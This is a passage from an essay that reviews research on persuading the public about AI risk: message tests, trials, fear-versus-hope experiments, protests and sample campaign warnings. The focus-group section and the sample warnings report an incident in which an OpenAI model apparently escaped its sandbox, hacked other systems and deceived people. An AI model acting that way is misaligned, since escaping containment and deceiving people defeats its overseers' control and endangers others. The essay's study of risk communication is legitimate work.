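The second step has not replicated. In a 1994 experiment, writing about their own death strengthened Americans' preference for someone who praised the United States over someone who criticised it. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, 2019) tested more than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories and failed to reproduce this effect, whether or not the original researchers helped. The average effect was 0.07 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.17. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same data in many different ways, and most of the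 analyses gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports another failure, with 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and 784 Americans online.

The failed replications remove much of the reason to think that extinction messages are bound to fail because they mention death. People may still avoid messages about death for simpler reasons. For example, Witte's model, which doesn't depend on terror management theory, predicts that frightened people will stop listening if they see nothing useful to do.

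Trippenbach and colleagues' own results also fit the first barrier badly. Their messages about weapons of mass destruction, which should also remind people of death, did better than those about inequality or mental health. In focus groups on harm to children, one of the two most successful themes, participants kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves.

#### Does a danger have to be personal?

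The third barrier is based on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. This may explain why a parent remembers a story about a chatbot and a child, but it doesn't show that people act only on dangers that could affect them.

One group in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey suggests that many people don't need a personal stake to act. Analysts sorted respondents into 20 groups by attitude and highlighted one, the World Guardians, which represents about 31 million people across the five countries. World Guardians thought their own jobs were fairly safe from AI, but they were almost twice as likely as other people to worry that it would make life harder for future generations. They also voted and signed petitions more than most. If they are typical of people who sign petitions, concern for others moves people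 to act at least as much as personal experience does.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an awkward case for their theory. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, frightened a large audience about a danger that could have ended civilisation. They argue that viewers had a reference point, because schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many older people had lived through the bombing of cities. This is plausible, but it means that people can care about an unprecedented catastrophe if they have seen a smaller disaster of the same kind.

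### Eighteen messages compared

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their argument on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They used 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction.

The method, called maximum difference scaling, works in four steps.

1. Each person sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
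2. She picks the most compelling and the least compelling of the four.
3. She does this 15 times, so she sees each message three or four times on average.
4. The researchers compare how often people picked each message as most and as least compelling. A score near zero means that the two were about equally common.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Scores varied least among the messages about children, which suggests that the theme mattered more than the exact words. Weapons of mass destruction came third, mainly because of Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling, and extinction scored lowest.

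Extinction ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. People over 65 responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs, although most have retired and their children have grown up. This is another sign that people respond to harms that would mostly fall on others.

The result has three main weaknesses. One is that it rests on only three messages about extinction, a small sample of what a campaigner could say. A single message can lower a whole theme's score, as happened with mental health. One of its three messages was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and without it the theme would have scored about zero.

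Another limitation is that the method only ranks messages. Ruth might pick jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least because both made her want to write to Congress, but jobs slightly more so. She might make the same choices if none of the messages would make her do anything. To find out how many people a message moves, researchers need a group that sees no message.

The most serious weakness of Trippenbach and colleagues' method is that people are poor judges of what will persuade them. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters asked people which climate messages would motivate them, then tested messages on 350,000 people on social media. According to the London School of Economics release *How climate movements can use social media* (2026), people said they preferred gentle, polite messages, but urgent messages about local flooding that told people what to do worked better in the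 field. That result supports Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to stay close to home, but undermines the method they used to reach it.

People in the focus groups cared a great deal about AI's effect on their jobs, but they rarely saw it as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. In terms of the five meanings of indifference, they were worried but not mobilised.

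Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in the answer. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make it look unpersuasive. But their employers plan and run campaigns, and the Seismic Foundation had already published a report linking AI to the things people care about most. The test results supported that strategy, though they could have contradicted it.

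### A randomised trial in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a trial that could measure action more directly. It described its plan while raising money for the research on Manifund, a website that funds charitable projects. The researchers would randomly assign people to eight conditions covering harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and extinction. They would then measure what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

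The trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, and the researchers published their analysis plan in advance. Participants read about AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. According to a later summary of the results, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
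|---|---|---|
| People | 1,063 Americans, October 2025 | 3,467 British adults, March 2026 |
| What they did | Picked the most and least compelling of four messages, 15 times | Read about AI harms, then reported their willingness to act |
| Best theme | Jobs | Environmental harms (100) |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 |
| Children or relationships | Second of six | 38 |
| Extinction | Last of six | 14 |

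The scores don't show how much more effective one message was than another in absolute terms. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers set the most effective harm at 100 and scaled the others to match. If so, environmental harms and extinction would score 100 and 14 whether they made 5% and 0.7% more people willing to act, or 20% and 2.8%. A campaigner who chose extinction over environmental harms would persuade about 4 fewer people in every 100 in the first case and about 17 fewer in the second.

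Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with roughly 3% in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, although people there had to finish the survey before they reached the link. But this figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show which harm persuaded people to sign, or how many would have signed without reading anything. Separating the harms would take large differences in signing rates. If the trial kept the eight conditions in its original plan, each group had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two groups only if the gap were about 8 percentage points or more.

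#### What turned concern into action

In the trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. People were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now and on harms to others, especially others they felt responsible for.

The result for anger matches van Zomeren and colleagues' research on protest, in which anger at injustice predicted action well. Anger may also explain part of extinction's low score. Ruth can easily be angry with a company that raises her electricity bill, while an extinction scenario often has no one to blame except a machine that doesn't exist yet. A campaigner could name the companies taking the risk and point out that nobody agreed to it. Extinction might then score higher, but the trial can't show this.

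The result for timing seems to conflict with Menon and Zhang's experiment, in which nearer dates for job losses did not increase support for any policy. The two findings are compatible if what matters is whether the harm has already begun. All three dates in the experiment were in the future, and people may treat 2026 and 2060 alike if nothing has happened yet. They don't have to trust a forecast to believe in a harm that is already in the news.

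These factors predicted action, but they may not have caused it, because people who were ready to act may already have been angrier.

### Extinction messages still raise concern

Some critics argue that talk of extinction is harmful because it distracts people from discrimination, misinformation and other problems that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about its present harms, and others about its benefits.

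Headlines about AI catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. People were more worried about present harms both before and after seeing the headlines. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) gives biased decisions and job losses as examples of these harms.

The same harms worried people most in the experiments and the message tests, but the experiments contradict the idea that people shut out extinction messages. If mortality avoidance were as strong as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, headlines about human extinction should have lowered concern or left it unchanged, but they raised it. However, a headline is a mild reminder of death, and people in a paid survey can't easily look away. The experiments also don't show what people did after they became more concerned.

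#### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument can also raise concern, at least among people who come to hear it. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, took questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took audience questions for another 13.

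*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 of about 180 attendees who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The rise looks smaller in the rest of the data. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. People who knew least about the subject changed their answers most.

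| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two self-described experts lowered their estimates, so the result in the last row could easily be due to chance. The pattern among the others is more convincing, and it resembles Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that personal stories worked best on people who knew little about an issue.

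The audience was not representative of the general public. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The speaker was also one of the two researchers. The study shows that an hour of argument can make willing listeners more worried, and that newcomers aren't necessarily put off by the subject. It did not measure whether anyone took action afterwards.

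#### Starting with the present

Campaigners can address both present harms and extinction by starting with one and moving to the other. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence.

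The most successful script began with current problems, such as jobs, privacy, data centres and harm to children. It then described an incident that showed new dangers emerging, followed by catastrophic harms that people or AI itself could cause in future. It ended with what the government should do.

In the first round, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and deceived people. The researchers replaced the warnings with this story, which most participants had not heard. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed like speculation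 to participants.

The distance hypothesis predicts this for distance in likelihood, because the incident turned a possibility into an actual event. The incident also gave people the reference point that Trippenbach and colleagues describe as missing. The participants' defences seem to have come more from disbelief than from fear of death, since people in the first round dismissed the danger as implausible and took it seriously once they had an example.

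Focus groups are weak evidence of how large such an effect is. Different people took part in each round, and the researchers also changed other parts of the script. They replaced an argument that AI makes people stupider with one that it is dehumanising, and they acknowledged that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film. Some of the improvement may have come from these changes, or from news coverage between the rounds.

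Participants supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, an emergency "kill switch" and tighter export controls on chips. Participants' doubts were mostly about response efficacy. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, and most of those men wanted a binding international agreement.

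### Marches, petitions and data centres

Protests seem to be the best evidence that the risk of extinction doesn't mobilise people. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, held its largest protest so far in London in February 2026, with about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project collapsed.

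Local opposition to data centres has also spread quickly. *Invisible AI* reports that Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted 833 opposition groups in 49 American states, up from 396. It also counted 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents had blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, though Data Center Watch cautions that activism was not the only cause of the delays. Majorities in both parties oppose new data centres in their area, including 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

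But data centres differ from extinction in perceived and actual control, as well as in how near the harm is. The residents know who wants to build, which officials will decide and on what date. They can meet in a school hall. The council may have five members, all of whom need local votes.

Ruth's letter to Congress was worth one cent to her, although the testing law was worth $100,000. Now suppose that a data centre near her home would cost her $5,000 in higher bills and a lower house price, and that her signature on a petition has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping it. Signing is worth $5 to her. So even if Ruth felt equally close to both dangers and cared only about herself, she would have 500 times as much reason to sign the petition as to write the letter, although the harm from the data centre is 20 times smaller.

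The campaigns' goals also depended on different authorities. A council can reject a planning application in one evening, while only governments can stop the riskiest AI research, and probably only by agreeing with one another. According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), a coalition marched in London on 28 February to ask for stronger safeguards, a global pause on frontier research and binding citizens' assemblies on AI. A marcher could reasonably doubt that the British government would strengthen safeguards soon, and it can't bring about a global pause alone.

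Extinction warnings do attract signatures when signing is easy. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, an online petition asking Congress for binding AI safety laws, had 29,455 signatures by late October 2026. It followed a public warning by Anthropic researchers and calls by several AI company leaders to slow down. It drew 16 times as many signatures as the Pennsylvania petition, but Care2 has a large international audience, while the Pennsylvania one came from a small town. The Care2 petition also covers cyberattacks and companies that want to regulate themselves, so some people may have signed for those reasons.

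Climate campaigners have brought people onto the streets with a message about extinction. In April 2019, Extinction Rebellion blocked major roads and bridges in London during 11 days of protest. The Week's *Climate change could end human race, say majority of Brits* (2019) reported a poll taken afterwards in which 54% of British adults agreed that climate change threatens humanity with extinction. A single poll can't show that the protests changed anyone's mind, but the protests do show that talk of extinction doesn't by itself stop people from acting. However, the climate movement had decades of organisation behind it, and its supporters could point to fires and floods.

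Message tests that report average scores can also miss the people who matter most to a small movement. A message that moves one person in a thousand to give up their weekends may help such a movement more than one that moves a hundred to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved them and others in the AI safety community to act, and they suspect that such people are unusual.

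### Would people who act on jobs or bills support measures against catastrophe?

Even if present harms are better at getting people to act, the action may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, because people tend to ask for a remedy that fits their complaint. The table lists some demands people might make and whether each would help.

| What moved people | What they might demand | Would it reduce the risk of extinction? |
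|---|---|---|
| A data centre nearby | Refuse planning permission | Very little, if the company builds somewhere else |
| Losing their jobs | Retraining or a tax on robots | No |
| Chatbots that harm children | Age limits | No |
| Chatbots that harm children | Independent testing before release | Possibly, if the tests also look for dangerous abilities |
| An AI that escaped and hacked others | Incident reports and a kill switch | Possibly, if companies can't evade the rules |

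Trippenbach and colleagues base their strategy on the fourth row. They argue that anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and that governments could later apply the same rules to catastrophic risks. Their model is the environmental movement, which joined air quality, wildlife and energy into a single cause, though they call the comparison a guide and not a prediction. They say the strategy could fail mainly if politicians settled for age limits or a symbolic ban and the public then lost interest. The industry could also dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

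Testing for one harm may not catch another. Checking whether a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to hurt himself requires transcripts and a psychologist, while checking whether a model can hack its way out of a laboratory requires security experts and access to the model before anyone else uses it. A law written for chatbot tests might apply only to products on sale, but the most dangerous model could be one that a company uses internally and never sells.

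However, concern about one AI harm doesn't seem to reduce concern about another. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites Hoes and Gilardi, who found that concern about extinction doesn't reduce concern about present harms. The Seismic Foundation's strategy depends on how concern about present harms affects concern about extinction, which is the reverse, but the finding still makes it less plausible that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among harms. In a report covered by Wired-Gov in 2026, the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, described a growing coalition against AI that spans extreme risks, copyright disputes and children's safety.

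Concern about a present harm can also increase support for regulating AI in general. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which negative messages about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulating AI. But most people already back safety standards, and the Engagious participants backed specific ones without fearing a catastrophe. Campaigners need people to act on that support, and nobody has tested whether someone who attends a meeting about a data centre will later write to Congress about testing AI models.

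An experiment could test this. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about a present harm, extinction, a present harm followed by extinction, or a topic unrelated to AI. Everyone would then see two real petitions, one against the present harm and one for independent testing of the most powerful models. Two months later, they would get another chance to act, to show whether any effect had lasted. If people who had read only about the present harm signed only the petition against it, that would be evidence against the Seismic Foundation's strategy. If people who had read about both harms signed the testing petition most often, campaigners would have a good reason to keep talking about extinction, as long as they raised a present harm first.

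## Can a warning about AI frighten people without making them give up?

A warning about AI can probably frighten people without making them stop supporting safety measures. In an experiment that compared frightening and hopeful articles about AI risk, the frightening one raised concern the most and also raised support for regulation. It is much less clear whether frightened readers would act. In a climate experiment, fewer people sent a letter to a politician after a grim message than after a hopeful one.

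### Fear and hope in one experiment

Johanna Roniger ran the AI experiment for a master's degree at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a control group. Every article explained that AI was advancing quickly and could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or it got out of control. The fear article dealt only with these risks. The hope article emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article began with fear and ended with hope. Participants reported how they had felt while reading, then rated the risk and answered questions about policy.

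| Outcome | What the articles did |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | Fear raised it most, followed by mixed and then hope |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three raised it, with no significant difference among them |
| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | Fear raised it most |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Fear and hope each raised it slightly |

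Among people who read the fear article, 9% gave extinction risk the highest rating on a 1-to-7 scale, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest rating. People found the fear article less credible than the other articles, which may have limited its effect.

Readers who felt more fear were more supportive of regulation, so fear alone should have put the fear article ahead. The hope article made up the difference, apparently because its readers were more confident that regulation would work and found it more believable. Roniger concluded that to win support, showing people that regulation can work seems even more important than frightening them. This fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the recommended action works. But Roniger did not randomly assign people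 to believe that regulation would work. Someone who generally trusts government agencies may both expect a new one to work and want it to exist.

For the pause, however, fear increased support and hope reduced it. This makes sense, because someone who has just read that engineers are making progress on safety has less reason to stop them. Hopeful information can therefore raise support for one policy and lower it for another.

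Witte's model predicts that the mixed article would do best because it combined a threat with a remedy. It didn't, perhaps because supporting a new agency in a survey takes no effort. Roniger also took the question from a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll in which 70% of Americans had already backed such an agency. If her groups were equal in size, each had 300 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 SD, so she could easily have missed a small advantage for the mixed article.

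The study has other weaknesses. Roniger wrote only one article for each condition, so any difference between conditions could come from a detail unrelated to fear or hope. She measured stated intentions rather than behavior. She acknowledged testing many outcomes without firm hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some differences are due to chance. She did not publish the dissertation in a journal.

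### Experiments that came close

Roniger's hope article was more cheerful than the fear article and more informative about remedies, so her results can't show whether the tone or the information mattered. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups the same frightening text and give only one group evidence that a particular measure works. No experiment on AI risk appears to have done this, or to have measured whether a warning makes people more fatalistic.

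*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. One packet, called Doomsday, emphasised severe, large-scale risks. The questions covered how far safety testing can prevent harm, which is close to response efficacy. But the researchers mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and no packet paired the Doomsday risks with a remedy.

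Two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tested whether the effect of telling people that scientists agree depends on efficacy, in this case how much people believe in what scientists can achieve together. However, the experiments measured support for beneficial uses of AI, not for safety measures.

Three survey experiments by the FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that studies how to talk about social issues, could help answer this question. *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the experiments, which included 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. In one, some people read that companies put profit above the public interest and that few rules restrained them. Others read the same criticism, followed by a description of a future in which people had worked together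 to make companies develop AI responsibly. The institute then asked whether society could realistically reduce bias in AI, a question about collective efficacy.

That is close to the missing experiment, but it tested messages about bias instead of extinction. The institute's published graphs show only how its messages changed people's understanding of AI, not their collective efficacy or their support for policies. The institute chose graphs that support its recommendations, so perhaps the messages had no clear effect on either. Publishing the other results would show whether they did.

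Social Change Lab wrote on Manifund that there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance. Its own trial then compared different harms but did not compare remedies.

### Good news can make people relax

Climate researchers have studied grim and hopeful messages for longer, and their results look contradictory at first. In 2016 the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that news of progress in reducing carbon emissions weakened people's motivation to tackle climate change. Yet in the Canadian experiment with 308 supporters of environmental groups, a hopeful message led to more action than a grim one.

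The Canadian experiment measured how many people sent a prepared letter to their Member of Parliament after reading one of two messages. Some read that the United Nations' climate panel had sounded a "code red for humanity", with wildfires and deadly heatwaves as examples. Others read that the pandemic had shown "how strong society is when we all work together" and that it was time for bold collective action. Overall, 87% said they would like to send the letter, but only 54% did. Stated willingness did not differ between the two groups, but *Code red for humanity or time for broad collective action?* reports that 59% of those who read the hopeful message sent the letter, compared with 46% of those who read the grim one.

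If the groups were equal in size, each had about 100 people, so a gap of 13 points is only borderline evidence of a real difference. The analysis also left out the control group, which read no message, so it can't show whether the hopeful message encouraged people or the grim one discouraged them. Among the most radical third of participants, those who felt more worried were more likely to send the letter. Grim messages may therefore work on committed activists even if they put off less committed supporters.

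The two studies offered different kinds of hope. Hornsey and Fielding's participants read that the problem was shrinking, which gave them less reason to act. The Canadians read that people are strong when they work together, a message about collective efficacy. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2019, using a survey of Americans. People with constructive hope think that humans can solve the problem and that others are already acting. People with false hope expect God or nature to solve it without human help. Constructive hope was associated with more support for climate policy and political engagement, and false hope with less of both.

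Doubt could be constructive too. People who feared that humanity might not act in time were also more engaged, while those who thought humans could do nothing were less engaged. These are correlations, and engaged people may become hopeful because they meet others who are acting. But they suggest that campaigners should worry less about whether a message is cheerful than about whether it gives people something to do.

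One false hope about AI is that the companies' engineers will sort everything out. Battiston and colleagues tested a similar optimistic statement about AI and jobs, and found that both it and the balanced statement made people less willing to sign a petition. The drop came mainly from people who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs beforehand. Many people have never formed an opinion about extinction risk either, so a campaigner who softens a warning with general good news about AI could lose the people she most needs to reach.

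The largest test of climate messages for collective action supports constructive hope. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports an experiment in which 31,324 Americans completed one of 17 short exercises. Positive messages did well. The most consistently effective exercise stressed that acting together works and feels good, without suggesting that the problem was solving itself.

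### Do claims of inevitability discourage action?

The claims "AI is coming whether we like it or not" and "AI will almost certainly kill us all" usually come from opposite camps, but either could convince Ruth that writing to Congress is pointless.

Some people who think AI is unstoppable stop looking for ways to prevent its harms. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) analysed online discussions of medical AI and found a group of resigned commenters who described its spread as inevitable, or thought that drug companies, governments and financiers would decide the matter regardless of what anyone else wanted. They talked more about adapting to AI than about reducing its risks. These comments can't show whether the belief or the inaction came first, because people who have already decided to do nothing may use inevitability as an excuse.

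However, a claim that harm is unavoidable can lead people to act. In one experiment, business decision-makers read different opinion articles about biased algorithms. Those who read that bias was inescapable became more likely to abandon the algorithm and have people do the work instead. Because they could refuse the technology, an unfixable flaw was a good reason to do so.

The same reasoning applies to extinction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that disaster is nearly certain if somebody builds superhuman AI, not that somebody will build it. A reader who notices the "if" has a strong reason to support a ban, but one who misses it may conclude that everyone is doomed. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters.

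| What a reader believes | Chance of extinction if nothing changes | Chance if governments ban superhuman AI | What the ban saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is likely, but a ban would work | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Extinction is likely, and a ban would hardly help | 90% | 89% | 1 point |
| Extinction is unlikely, but a ban would halve the risk | 2% | 1% | 1 point |

The two readers who put the risk at 90% are equally alarmed, but the first has 80 times as much reason to support a ban as the second. The second has no more reason to support one than the third, who thinks the danger is slight. A warning that mentions only the 90% risk leaves readers to guess how much a ban would reduce it.

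Yudkowsky has also tried to give people a reason to act when survival looks very unlikely. In a 2022 essay he proposed that people who expect to lose aim to "die with dignity", and he measured dignity by how much they improved humanity's odds of survival. By this measure, raising the chance from 1% to 2% is worth about as much as raising it from 10% to 18%, because each roughly doubles the odds. This may motivate people who already work on AI safety. But most people don't measure success this way, and someone like Ruth might hear only that we are going to lose.

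Research on climate change suggests that people who are fatalistic about it tend to do less. In a 2019 cross-national study, Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith found that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to change their behaviour or to be willing to pay to address it. As with the resigned commenters, the belief could cause inaction or be an excuse for it.

*Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), a press release about a study of 418 people in Britain, reports that those who felt fearful supported climate policies more, while those who felt dread supported them less. The Anglia Ruskin University researchers describe dread as overwhelming fear combined with a sense of inevitability. They suggest that manageable fear motivates people and that dread makes policies seem pointless.

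The idea is plausible, but the study is a weak test of it. It measured how people felt at that moment, not how they felt about climate change, so someone who reported dread could have been dreading an operation. The study compared ten emotions, so one or two could have been linked to policy support by chance. It also doesn't show that frightening people more turns fear into dread.

People can also be pessimistic about one remedy without being fatalistic. An essay published by Transforming Society expresses doubt that the European Union's AI Act will make AI safe, but it rejects the idea that AI's spread is inevitable and raises the possibility of direct action instead. Ruth could likewise conclude from a weak law that she should campaign for a stronger one.

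A campaigner can answer claims of inevitability with examples. *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay on AI governance, points out that Congress regulated railways, electricity and nuclear power without mastering the engineering. It argues that regulation worked when people could see the harm, the government could control a central point such as a power station, and a permanent body of experts enforced the rules. Regulation was weaker for internet platforms and financial derivatives, whose harms were gradual and spread out.

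AI meets some of these conditions. Only a few companies can train the most powerful models, so governments can focus their controls on them. But nobody has seen a human extinction, and the companies can move some work abroad. The examples show that it is possible to control a technology's spread, but not that controlling AI will be as easy as licensing a reactor.

### The case for blunt warnings

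People who favour blunt warnings often start by appealing to honesty. If Soares believes AI will probably kill everyone, he would mislead his audience by talking only about chatbots and jobs. He has also argued that people who raise the danger apologetically encourage listeners to treat it as embarrassing.

A blunt warning may also be the only kind that justifies a drastic remedy. Few people would support an international halt to the most advanced AI research because of biased hiring software, but many would if they thought the research might kill their children. Roniger's results fit this, since the fear article raised support for a pause the most.

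Some evidence supports blunt warnings. After Soares's talk at Harvard, Kestin and Soares found that 96% of respondents agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, up from 93%. Agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise. The social media test on 350,000 people provides stronger evidence. LSE reported that pairing urgent instructions with pictures of climate damage worked best, so the test supports blunt warnings combined with instructions, not blunt warnings alone.

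Politicians may respond differently from the public. ControlAI, a small campaign group, used warnings of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, cites this success even though it argues against leading with extinction in public campaigns. The difference is probably that a parliamentarian can propose a law, question a minister and vote. She already has much of the control that Ruth lacks, so a campaigner mainly needs to convince her that the danger is real.

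### The case against them

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* does not dispute that AI could be catastrophic, but argues that ordinary people organise around harms that are specific, local and possible to fight, and that their pressure keeps laws in place when companies lobby against them. On this view, extinction is a suitable subject for a meeting with a minister but not for a leaflet. Trippenbach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their message tests.

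Others object mainly to the certainty of the warnings. Helena's *Charting a third way for AI* criticises people who dismiss the dangers of AI, but also argues that some who warn about them have crossed from useful concern into "despondent fatalism". The Norwegian psychologist Per Espen Stoknes similarly argued that years of apocalyptic stories about climate change had led people to feel guilty, deny the problem or stop listening.

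*Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk* uses Witte's model to extend the worry to policymakers, arguing that those who think the danger is severe but doubt their tools will delay or make empty gestures. It presents no new data. ControlAI's success in getting parliamentarians to sign a statement is some evidence against the paper's argument, although signing a statement is much easier than passing a law.

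Experiments only partly support the critics. Fear appeals did not backfire on average in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, but the bleak text in the 63-country climate test seemed to lower policy support among people who were not already convinced. In an American experiment in 2011, dire climate messages also increased scepticism among people who believed that the world is basically just. Such people may find it easier to doubt a warning of extinction than to accept that everyone could die because of a few companies' mistakes.

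The disagreement is partly about whom the warning is for. A few hundred people who will leave their jobs to work on AI safety may respond best to the most frightening version, while parliamentarians may only need to be convinced that the warning is true. A campaigner can't learn much from either group about what would move Ruth, who is already convinced and can't pass a law.

### Two sample warnings

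Suppose a campaigner wants Ruth to support compulsory testing of powerful AI models and to write to her representative about it. She could send her this warning:

> AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at almost everything. Hundreds of experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction. In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and hacked others.

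Or she could send the same text with a second paragraph:

> Outside testers can find dangerous flaws that a company has missed. In 2025, American and British government testers found ways around OpenAI's safeguards, and the company fixed the flaws. Testing won't remove the danger, but Congress could require it for every powerful model. You can email your representative today and ask for a law requiring it.

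Both versions should make Ruth more worried, mainly because of the incident, which also won over sceptical conservatives in the Engagious focus groups. The longer version might worry her slightly less, just as Roniger's mixed article worried its readers slightly less.

The added paragraph should have more effect on Ruth's support for the law. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, fear appeals that included a statement that the recommended action works had about twice the effect of the others, but most were about health, so the gain for AI could be modest. The sentence about government testers is the most important because it answers Ruth's doubt that testing achieves anything. Telling her she is capable of sending an email would probably add little, but a link to a prepared letter would save her time.

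Admitting that testing won't remove the danger might weaken the appeal, since people like to solve a problem completely. But it might also make the message more believable. Roniger's fear article lost some of its effect because people found it less credible.

The evidence a campaigner needs depends on the measure they propose. The 2025 tests would be irrelevant to a campaign for a ban on superhuman AI, or even harm it, because they suggest that companies can find and fix the flaws in their models. That campaign would instead need evidence that governments could detect a secret project, for example by tracking the specialised chips that large training runs require.

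The added paragraph also combines the evidence, the request and the admission, so if it worked better, nobody could tell which was responsible. Researchers could test them separately, and they should give the other group an extra paragraph of the same length about something else, so that length doesn't explain the result.

### When reassurance is misleading

A message can raise perceived control without giving people any more real control. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, recommends explaining that AI is different from human intelligence because this "reduces fatalism and fear". The evidence comes largely from interviews and focus groups. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that some participants who had thought AI could take over human societies seemed reassured to hear that it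 has no consciousness, and began to describe it as a technology that humans can control.

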